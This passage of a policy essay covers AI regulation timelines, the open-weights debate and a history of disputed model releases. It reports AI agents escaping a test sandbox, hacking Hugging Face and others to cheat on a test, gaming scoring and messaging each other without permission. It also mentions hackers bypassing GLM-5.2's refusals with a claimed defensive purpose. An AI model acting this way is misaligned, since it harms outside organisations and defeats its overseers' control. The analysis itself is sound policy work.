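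Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) adds that developing a model, not just deploying it, can bring a company under the Illinois law. The article also finds that the main disclosure duties in the state laws still depend on deployment, so authorities learn about training only indirectly, through the audits and the risk assessments of internal use.

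Neither New York nor Illinois can have enforced its law yet. California's has been in force for eleven months, but its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone, which may not count under either provision.

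### How regulators learned of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems when two of them, including its flagship model Sol, escaped the supposedly secure test environment. Stan recounts that they reached the internet through a flaw in another company's software that the company did not yet know about, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. METR later found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages without permission and that about 700 joined the attack.

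OpenAI itself announced the break-in. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高. Yet Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI also reported it to the AI Office. Both accounts can be true if the report followed the post. Either way, the Office's information came from the company, and in July it had no power to demand more.

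A second case looks worse for the reporting system. In May, OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and according to independent security researchers, they tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw there. The researchers made this public in September. OpenAI responded that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. It had filed no incident report with the AI Office about RubyGems or about another episode, in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised message board.

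The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but does not make clear how serious an incident must be. Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly. If OpenAI's account of RubyGems is right, there may have been nothing to report. But the company made that judgement alone, and the Office could question it only after outsiders had investigated. A shorter deadline would not have helped, because a reporting deadline starts only when the company recognises that it has an incident.

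These cases fit the idea that regulators are late because they lack information. The Office learned of one incident from the developer, and the public learned of the other from independent researchers. Neither was found through an inspection. Two incidents at one company are a small sample, though, and an incident the Office found itself might well stay confidential until it led to a formal decision.

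### Does the Act cover a model that nobody has released?

By October the AI Office had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The European Commission asked, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments they cannot break out of. It also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss models that had escaped control.

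The companies may have a good legal answer. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A "provider" is a company that places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Huxiu reads these definitions together, and on that reading the duties to test a model, secure it and report serious incidents all seem to depend on a release. They would not cover a model still inside the laboratory, when its developer knows least about it.

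According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report this incident but that a company might not have to report the next one.

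Sol's part in the attack probably makes the Commission's position easier, because Sol was a commercial model and OpenAI clearly owed duties for it. An identical break-in by unreleased models alone would be harder to deal with. Nobody has tested that case in court, and until someone does, models used internally before release fall into a gap in the law as well as in what regulators know. The same gap exists for open-weight developers, because an authority that can act only once a model is on the market can start only at about the time the weights can no longer be recalled.

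### California's suit against OpenAI

Hugging Face, the victim, did not publicly pursue OpenAI and worked with it to repair the damage, Huxiu reports, so it brought no case that might have settled who was responsible. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, about four months after the break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

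The suit concerns how OpenAI built and tested its models, rather than a missed deadline or an unpublished report. SB 53 mostly leaves those methods to the company to decide and describe. The stakes also exceed the law's penalties, which at $1 million per violation would be very small for a company of OpenAI's size. Any large award, or any order to change the company's methods, would therefore have to rest on other law.

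OpenAI had already given its account of the break-in on 26 August. According to Huxiu's summary, the company acknowledged that its models, running with lowered safeguards, had gamed their scoring, pursued their goals for too long and communicated without permission. It called the incident a "warning shot". OpenAI can point out that testing hacking ability requires a model that does not refuse to hack, so the lowered safeguards were part of the method rather than evidence of carelessness. It also published its findings and let METR investigate.

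Foreseeability may be the hardest point for OpenAI. Huxiu reports that safety experts found OpenAI's team had noticed in May that agents were communicating unusually, and let training continue. If California can prove that, it can argue that OpenAI had two months' warning of the behaviour that made the July attack possible. OpenAI can reply that odd messages between agents are very different from a break-in at another company. The court has not yet ruled on the question, and the allegations remain unproven.

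The AI Office sent its first letters about a month after the break-in became public, while California took nearly four months to sue. But the Office was asking questions, whereas California had to state in its complaint what the defendant did wrong. Neither authority stopped an attack in progress, and no law gave them the means to do so.

### Two calendars compared

The first formal request came 387 days, or almost 13 months, after the EU's duties began. Z.ai published GLM-5 in February 2026, halfway through that period, and GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 by the end of August, a rate of roughly one model every two months. At that pace, a developer could release about six versions in 387 days.

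The comparison is a little unfair to the EU. Its legislators planned a year without enforcement powers, and that year will not recur. The Commission can also ask a company about its security or monitoring in general, rather than about one model, and the answer will hold for several versions. A new version does not always bring a new danger. GLM-5.1 could have been a small improvement, in which case little was lost if no regulator looked at it.

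It is fairer to measure the AI Office's speed from 2 August 2026, when it had its powers. It sent its first letter 22 days later, which is quick for any authority. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after it began offering the model as a service. If an authority had started work on the day of that launch and moved as fast as the AI Office did in August, it would have sent its first letter ten days after the weights were published. The documents, the evaluation and any order to restrict the model would have come later.

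Speeding up the Office would therefore do little for models released on this schedule, and it would need to start earlier. The Act helps with this in one way, by requiring a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the computation threshold, which the company often knows well before release. But this depends on companies outside Europe sending the notice. The developers Euronews names are American, which shows that the Commission is willing to pursue foreign companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic both sell services in Europe and have signed the code of practice. A company that offers Europeans only a free download has less to lose by not replying to the Commission.

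### What a short record can support

The EU's enforcement powers are four months old, California's law is less than a year old, and the other two state laws have yet to take effect, so one large fine or lost court case could change the overall record. It is fairly clear from the public sequence of dates that legislators caused most of the EU's delay so far and the Office only a tiny share. The Office has published no evaluation of a model, so the dates don't indicate how quickly it will complete one.

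It is also hard to count the cases in which the rules worked. A company that delays a model after a worrying result in its own assessment, or fixes a weakness after a conversation with the Office, does not appear in any list of cases. Much of the rest is confidential. The Commission promises confidentiality to whistleblowers and to people who complain about a developer, and California exempts its incident reports from public-records requests. A small number of published cases can therefore mean either that companies mostly obey the rules or that nobody is checking.

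Companies seem to respond to the prospect of enforcement. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, advises developers to decide in advance who will answer a formal request and who will check the answer, because a wrong answer may itself bring a penalty. In September OpenAI announced an internal framework to speed up reporting of misaligned behaviour, less than a week after the RubyGems researchers published their findings and about three weeks after the first EU requests. It was also facing public criticism from current and former employees of AI companies. Any of these could have prompted the framework, so it does not prove that the Act changed OpenAI's conduct.

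Somewhat better evidence is due in 2027, when California's Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing yearly summaries of the incidents companies report to it. The summaries will be anonymous, but readers will at least be able to compare the number of reported incidents with the number that journalists and independent researchers have found.

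## The arguments for and against releasing frontier weights

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia and 24 other companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. Three days later, Dario Amodei published a reply on behalf of Anthropic. Together, the two texts contain most of the arguments in the dispute over frontier weights. Both appeared after the launch of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and while the Trump administration was considering action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

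### Where the letter and Anthropic agree

Neither side wants to ban open weights. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that other people's modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they still think prohibition is the wrong response. Amodei writes that Anthropic has never asked for a ban. He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agrees that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, "at least for some use cases".

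Both sides want targeted action on distillation. The signatories defend it as a common way to improve a model, which Willison found surprising, but want legal and commercial measures against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". Amodei supports such measures against industrial-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. The two sides might disagree once a law is drafted, because neither says exactly which distillation should be illegal. Enforcement would also be difficult. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amodei admits a company can often identify the accounts involved only after much of the distillation has happened.

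### Where they disagree

The signatories write that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", because many outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Amodei disagrees that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He slightly overstates the signatories' position, since they hedged their main claim with "may", although they assert without a hedge that open models broaden defensive capability. Both sides leave some room for doubt about whether openness makes AI safer, but they differ more sharply on what governments should do in the meantime.

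Amodei wants mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. The signatories ask the government to invest in evaluation frameworks but do not call for mandatory tests. They want the government to avoid "premature restrictions", and they favour protections against demonstrated harms.

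The difference would matter most for a model that failed testing. The developer of a closed model could add filters or monitoring and try again, but the developer of an open-weight model would have to fix the problem in the weights themselves, and if it could not, the model might never be released. A rule that treated both kinds of model alike could therefore block more open releases than closed ones. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Amodei does not say what should follow a failed test, so it is hard to tell how fair the accusation is. He does say that testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. If China did not cooperate, the rule would restrain American developers while Chinese developers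 kept releasing weights.

### Who signed, and what they stand to gain

Reports give different numbers of signatories because the list kept growing. The original letter had 25. Willison gave 235 in a 2 August post, in a passage taken from his newsletter. Microsoft put the total at more than 270 on 3 August, and its August copy of the letter lists 273 names.

Many signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) estimates that running the most capable version of Kimi K3 takes several million dollars' worth of them. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, says Nvidia also benefits when AI development is spread across many companies, none of them strong enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models. The State of AI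 points out that Amazon's cloud service sells both Claude and open-weight models, so anything that shortens the catalogue would hurt its business. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in startups, many of which want cheap models. University researchers who support openness also have a stake. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, says his own research depends on open models.

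Anthropic has the opposite interest. It sells access to closed models, has released no open-weight ones and was preparing to list on the stock market, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. OpenAI and Google also depend on closed models, and neither signed the letter at first. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that the three companies would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google joined over the first weekend, after press coverage had focused on their absence. Signing went against their most obvious commercial interest, but the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing anything.

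### Recall and monitoring

The case against release usually begins with irreversibility. Nobody can recall published weights, and some dangers appear only after a model is in use, so a developer should have stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before opening a service it can switch off. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that irreversibility makes every precaution before release more important. Amodei cites it as one reason open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones, though he wants mandatory testing for both.

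Supporters of open release mostly accept the premises but dispute how much follows from them. Frank, in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, published by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that foreign open models will remain available whatever American policy does. A developer achieves little by withholding a model if an equally capable one is already available. The letter's signatories add that attackers can also steal the weights of closed models, which are then just as hard to recover as released ones. These are good replies for the tenth open-weight model to reach a given level of ability, but much weaker ones for the first, when no equivalent is available and the original may still be safe from theft.

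The second argument is that the developer of an open-weight model cannot see how people use it, so misuse can continue for longer before anyone finds it. Artzi, who is sympathetic to open models, accepts that safeguards on closed ones have some value even though people can get round them. He compares an open model to a pistol left on the table and a closed one to a pistol locked in a cabinet.

The best reply is that monitoring often fails to separate good uses from bad. A criminal looking for flaws in a program sends much the same requests as the program's own maintainers. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that sellers' safeguards mainly constrain people who follow the rules. It cites an attack by a model whose operator had switched off the model's restrictions, while the victim had less capable tools. The description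 fits OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Monitoring probably works better in biology, where far fewer people have a legitimate reason to ask how to make a virus more contagious.

### Attackers and defenders

Amodei's most serious argument against some releases is about biological weapons:

1. A sufficiently capable model may help someone quickly make a pandemic-level virus into a weapon from widely available materials.
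2. Defending against such a virus takes years even in the best case. Amodei's example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines.
3. Published weights reach everyone, including the few people who would attempt this, and nobody can withdraw them.
4. Publishing such a model would therefore help attackers more than defenders.

Amodei presents the first premise as a worry that testing should confirm or rule out. Frank thinks the premise is mistaken because the real obstacles are hands-on skill, access to a laboratory, materials, equipment and screening by the companies that make DNA to order. Closed models can also supply much of the same written help. He wants Congress to strengthen controls on biology directly and leave open models alone.

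Newer evidence on hands-on skill weakens Frank's argument. In early 2024, two studies found that language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. By August 2025, OpenAI was testing gpt-oss-120b on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the best models on this test came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. Answering questions about laboratory work is still very different from doing it, and no model can supply equipment or get an order past a screening company. The dispute is therefore about how much of the remaining difficulty comes from a lack of knowledge, though better screening would help whichever side is right.

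The letter's signatories use cybersecurity as their example. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to find weaknesses and respond, and that open weights give them that access. The programmer who created the database Redis, who writes as antirez, says that volunteers who maintain open-source software but are outside the restricted cybersecurity programmes miss bugs they could find with such models. He expects people with bad intentions to get hold of frontier models anyway or train open ones for the purpose.

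Whether attackers or defenders benefit more from published weights depends on several things. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them, but defenders know their own systems and can test them at scale. Publication gives both sides the same model on the same day, and defenders still have to write a fix and persuade everyone to install it. Releasing the model to defenders first would give them a head start, though volunteers of the kind antirez describes might again be left out.

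Nathan Lambert, whose newsletter Interconnects signed the letter, had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Mythos had come out with open weights in April 2026. A wave of serious software vulnerabilities in October made him reconsider. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the claim but is nervous about it, and now expects an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the site.

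The two sides are partly arguing about different fields. The signatories base their case on software, where defenders can fix a flaw once they know about it, and their letter never mentions biology. Amodei's argument is based on biology, where no fix is quick. Both could be right, but a general frontier model has both sets of abilities in the same weights, so a developer cannot release the useful cybersecurity skills alone unless it can first remove the biological ones.

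### Cost, competition and control

The economic argument for release is that public weights let anyone host or adapt a model, so companies compete to offer it, prices fall and more organisations can afford AI. The signatories recommend saving frontier models for the hardest problems and using cheaper, specialised ones for everything else. Frank gives the example of Lindy, an AI assistant whose makers replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash. The founder of another startup told Frank that open models had cut his personal AI bill from $800 a month to nothing.

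Amodei accepts most of this. It is harder to say who will pay for training. Artzi notes that volunteers can donate their labour to open-source software, but training a model also takes expensive hardware and energy. If open developers rely on distillation, they partly depend on what closed developers spend. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay in favour of openness, concedes that perhaps only companies with profitable side businesses will give frontier models away, and perhaps only for a time. Today's low prices are therefore weak evidence of what open models will cost users in ten years.

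Releasing weights also gives users control over their own systems. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patients' data to anyone, can adapt the model to its work, and does not depend on a supplier that might change or withdraw it. In the summer of 2026, American export controls took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios. Customers had to wait or switch, but anyone with a copy of the weights could have kept using the models. The episode also supports the case against release, because the government could stop the models only while Anthropic alone held the weights.

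Customers who rent a model as large as Kimi K3 still depend on a hosting company, but they can switch to another host and keep the same model, which customers of a closed developer often cannot do.

### Outside scrutiny and research

Another argument for release is that outsiders must be able to examine a model to find its faults, and a closed service shows them only its answers. Researchers need the weights to study a model's internal workings and for some kinds of security research. Closed developers also regularly retire old models, which makes it impossible to repeat experiments on them. Safeguards can hinder research too. One group needed models without safety filters to simulate human behaviour online, including abuse. Casper and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with the risks of open-weight models, also list more open research and testing among the benefits of such models.

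The signatories compare this with open-source software, whose public code lets many people find and repair mistakes. The comparison works well for finding faults but poorly for repairing them. When the maintainers of a web server publish a repair for a dangerous bug, nearly everyone who runs the server wants to install it, but if a model will help with a weapon, the people who want that help will keep the old copy. Public weights also reveal little about the training data, which researchers need to trace the sources of a model's biases.

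A developer could get some of the same benefit by giving selected researchers access to the weights without publishing them. But the developer would then choose who inspects its model, and many academics, journalists and foreign researchers would probably not get access.

### Power in a few hands

Most of the economy may come to depend on frontier AI. If a few companies control it, they can set its price and rules, and a failure at one of them can affect everybody. Publishing weights protects against this concentration of power by letting other organisations run capable models themselves. The signatories make this argument briefly, and *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns of a "digital feudalism" in which workers, small businesses and public agencies must rent their tools from a handful of companies. Open weights also let users change what a model may say or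 do, which the developer of a closed model decides alone.

The main reply is that open weights spread only some of this power. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) finds that they are more likely to increase competition among companies that build applications, and that their effect on competition among model developers is uncertain. They are unlikely to reduce the power of the few companies that supply chips and computing power, such as Nvidia. Any benefit also depends on developers continuing to release their weights. Meta was long the leading American advocate of open models, but by August 2025 it had delayed its largest and was suggesting it might keep its best future models closed.

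Amodei also worries about power, mainly that of authoritarian governments. He most fears that one of them, most likely China's, will build stronger models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He writes that this danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, since the worst model might be one trained in secret for an army. He would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. Open weights could still help the governments he fears, because their publisher cannot cut off the Chinese military as a closed developer can.

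### Marginal risk

Many of these replies depend on what attackers could do anyway. The standard tool for this comparison comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They define the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which these models increase society's risk from intentional misuse, beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. A low marginal risk does not mean that the danger itself is small. To assess it for one kind of misuse, an analyst goes through six steps:

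1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk or get past those defences.
5. Judge how easily society could build new defences.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six showed by itself that open models made society less safe, though they did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

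They also assessed two cases in February 2024, long before GLM-5.3. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people. Anyone could train an open image model to depict a particular person, the results were already hurting people, and the models ran on ordinary laptops, so defence was difficult. They found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, partly because they knew of no criminals who had successfully used open models this way. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and said the risk would change as models improved. The software risk now needs to be reassessed, and their method can still be used to do so.

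Kapoor and colleagues did not intend the six steps to settle whether to release a model. The steps leave out the benefits of release and any danger that nobody has thought of. A comparison made on the day of release also leaves out later changes to the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that further training by users can weaken a model's protections, and recommends fresh tests after any important change to the model's training, tools or abilities. A developer can follow that advice for its own versions, but not for the thousands that other people make.

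### How small steps add up

The result also depends on the baseline the analyst compares the new model with. Suppose risk stands at 100 before the first of five releases, and each release raises the existing risk by 10%.

| Release | Risk afterwards | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110.0 | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 121.0 | 10% | 21% |
| Third | 133.1 | 10% | 33% |
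| Fourth | 146.4 | 10% | 46% |
| Fifth | 161.1 | 10% | 61% |

Suppose five successive releases each add 10% to the total risk. A rule that allowed each release to add up to 15% to the risk from existing models would approve all five, and the total would rise by about 61%. A rule that allowed up to 30% more than the original level would stop the third. Developers could also get round the first rule by taking smaller steps. Ten releases that each added 4.9% would produce roughly the same total, and every one would look harmless. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* makes this objection and adds that the problem grows with the number of developers. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

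The *International AI Safety Report* calls this pattern a "boiling frog" scenario. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the point to open weights and rejects any policy that judges an open release only against the developer's previous one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether they are comparing a model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available.

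Companies do use moving baselines. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety frameworks of at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework let it weaken its safeguards if a rival had released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that this did not meaningfully raise the overall risk and that OpenAI stayed more protective than the rival. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can reliably judge a rival's abilities and safeguards from outside.

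In biology, gpt-oss-120b scored about as well as DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models of the time, so by this measure its release added little to what was already available. But all of these models scored close to expert level. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that developers make such release decisions alone, without shared standards.

Judging releases by marginal risk has a reasonable defence. The calculation above assumes that every release adds risk and that defences never improve, but a model that only matches existing ones may add almost none, and defenders may reduce the total risk between releases. Percentages also mean little without a starting figure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example of a 5% rise in deaths, which would be far worse for heart attacks than for shark attacks. A fixed baseline also has a weakness, because refusing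 the fifth release would leave in place the 46% added by the first four.

Marginal risk therefore shows how much one developer would reduce the danger by holding back, but not whether the total risk has become too high. A reader's comment on *marginal risk is bs* gives an example in which each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has only a 10% chance of making it safe. The chance of disaster is 89.3%, compared with 86.4% if there were only two developers. Each of the three can truthfully say that it adds less than three percentage points, assuming the other two go ahead. Only an agreement or a law that covers all three could reduce the remaining risk.

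### Positions that fit neither camp

Dean Ball personally supports open models but now works at OpenAI. After the launch of Kimi K3, he called open models "inherently decelerationist" in a post quoted by Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. He claims they slow investment in AI and escape government control. Free models take customers from the companies that spend the most on new ones, which gives investors less reason to fund the next generation. The letter's signatories instead expect competition to spur innovation.

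If Ball is right, some people who fear rapid progress have a reason to welcome open weights, and some who want faster progress have a reason to oppose them. But a slowdown caused by lost revenue would differ from the deliberate one that AI company employees discussed in "Pacing the Frontier". Nobody could decide when it began or ended, and it would not improve oversight of models already in circulation.

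Others think the dispute over open weights distracts from a more urgent danger, the frontier models that companies have not released. danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argues that the greatest risk comes from AI systems that build ever more powerful successors. This takes the most capable models and enormous computing power, and the frontier companies have both. danielms, who discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, wants governments to stop frontier development and thinks this doesn't require banning open weights. Events that summer gave the argument some support. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, reported that models at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped internal tests and hacked outside companies, which did not require published weights.

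However, urgency is a poor reason to postpone dealing with open weights. Open-weight models have been matching closed ones within months, so a dangerous ability that exists inside a laboratory today could be in a downloadable model next year. danielms thinks the gap is probably widening, which would allow more time. If governments stopped the frontier companies and left everyone else alone, open developers could catch up, and governments would again have to decide what to do about open weights.

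The essay in AI Frontiers takes a third position, that openness should be the default until there is good evidence of harm. It argues that regulators treat other general-purpose technologies this way, and that restrictions should be a last resort because they have downsides of their own. Its claim in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages" is hard to defend for hacking after GLM-5.3.

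AI Frontiers' practical proposals are closer to Amodei's than its rhetoric suggests. If necessary, it would require frontier developers to get an independent evaluation before release, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI or UK AISI, and document their reasons for releasing the model. The two still disagree about what should happen when the evaluation is inconclusive. AI Frontiers would let the developer release the weights, since vague fears could otherwise keep the best models closed indefinitely. But if the fears turned out to be justified, the evidence would arrive after the weights were already public, so the safety of this default depends on the tests done before release.

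## Disputed releases from GPT-2 to GLM-5.3

The dispute over releasing language models began with GPT-2, an OpenAI program that continued whatever text a user gave it. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by today's standards. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest version, which had less than a tenth as many parameters. The company feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse.

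Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some accused it of seeking publicity. Critics also complained that nobody outside the company could check its results. Others welcomed the delay as a precedent for later, more dangerous models. No government intervened. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement. It wrote then that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

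Outside researchers used the delay to test for misuse. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, for example, fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda. But two graduate students at Brown University had already published their own model of the same size in August, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, so people could get a model like the one OpenAI was still withholding.

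### LLaMA and Meta's changes of course

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, and its licence ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the weights kept circulating.

Critics expected a wave of spam and fraud, while supporters expected a burst of research. The research came within weeks. A Stanford group spent less than $600 fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions, and a volunteer wrote a program that ran it on an ordinary laptop.

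The first official response came on 6 June, about three months after the leak. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on a Senate subcommittee for technology law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They warned of fraud, malware, harassment and invasions of privacy, and asked how Meta had assessed these risks before distributing the model. The letter had no legal force. Six weeks later Meta released Llama 2, this time letting almost anyone download the weights and use them commercially.

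Meta went on to publish larger models, including Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Its biggest version had 405 billion parameters and performed almost as well as the best closed models of the time. Zuckerberg wrote in an essay that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed platform, and that it lost little by giving models away because it did not sell access to them.

His position changed the following year. Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers, and Meta held back the largest version. In July Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of new safety risks. Those risks may have been the reason, but Meta was also spending heavily to catch up with rivals and had more to gain from keeping a successful model to itself. Knight (2026), in *The Powerful Chinese AI Model Experts Warned About Is Here*, wrote that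 Meta had appeared to abandon open-source AI but now seemed poised to lead the American challenge with Muse Spark. In under four years, Meta went from restricted access to open release, then to caution and partly back again, without any law requiring these changes.

### DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss

The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence on 20 January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, meaning it worked through a problem at length before answering. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1, whose full version had come out only the month before. DeepSeek had said that the final training run of R1's base model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

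Investors concluded that AI might need far fewer chips than they had assumed, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Amodei argued that the release made export controls on chips more important, because Chinese developers could do even more with more hardware. Supporters of open models saw a strong reasoning model that anyone could study and run.

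Italy's data protection authority blocked the DeepSeek app ten days after the release, and Taiwan and Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices. These measures dealt with a service that sent users' data to China. They did not stop anyone from running the weights on their own computer, where the data would stay.

After R1, publishing flagship weights became the usual strategy for Chinese developers, and Western companies began to build on their models. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that the American company Cursor based its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. R1 also affected OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote less than two weeks after R1's release that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source.

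OpenAI announced in March 2025 that it would release an open-weight model, then postponed the release twice. Altman said in July that the second delay was for more safety tests, since the company could not take the weights back. On 5 August it released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before releasing them, it deliberately trained them for harmful uses to test how dangerous they became. In 2019 OpenAI had mainly discussed what criminals might do with its weights, but in 2025 Altman also hoped that people everywhere would build on an open technology "created in the United States, based on democratic values".

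Thirteen days before OpenAI released the models, the White House had published a plan that encouraged American companies to develop open models, so OpenAI faced no official resistance. The models became popular, but American weights did not become the usual starting point for large open models.

### GLM-5.2 and the warnings of June 2026

Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026. That week the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its most advanced models (Invezz, 2026). Jie Tang, Z.ai's founder, used the launch to argue that the path to artificial general intelligence "must never be enclosed by high walls". Z.ai released the weights three days after the launch.

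Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get round GLM-5.2's refusals. One method was to tell the model that the user wanted to protect a company from attack. Travis Lanham, of the security company Armadin, warned that an attacker could fine-tune the model for a particular target without any provider seeing it. Jason Baker, of GuidePoint Security, was more sceptical. He had seen a lot of AI-written malware that was not very good, and thought most criminals still lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale.

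CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the weights appeared. It found that GLM-5.2 had probably been the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time of its release. The finding came too late to influence the release, though it could still help defenders prepare.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a paid service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. Demand was so high that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers, according to Caixin Global (2026). Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned on launch day that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might exaggerate how reliably K3 handled real work. Nobody outside the company could check this by inspecting the model, because the weights were not yet public.

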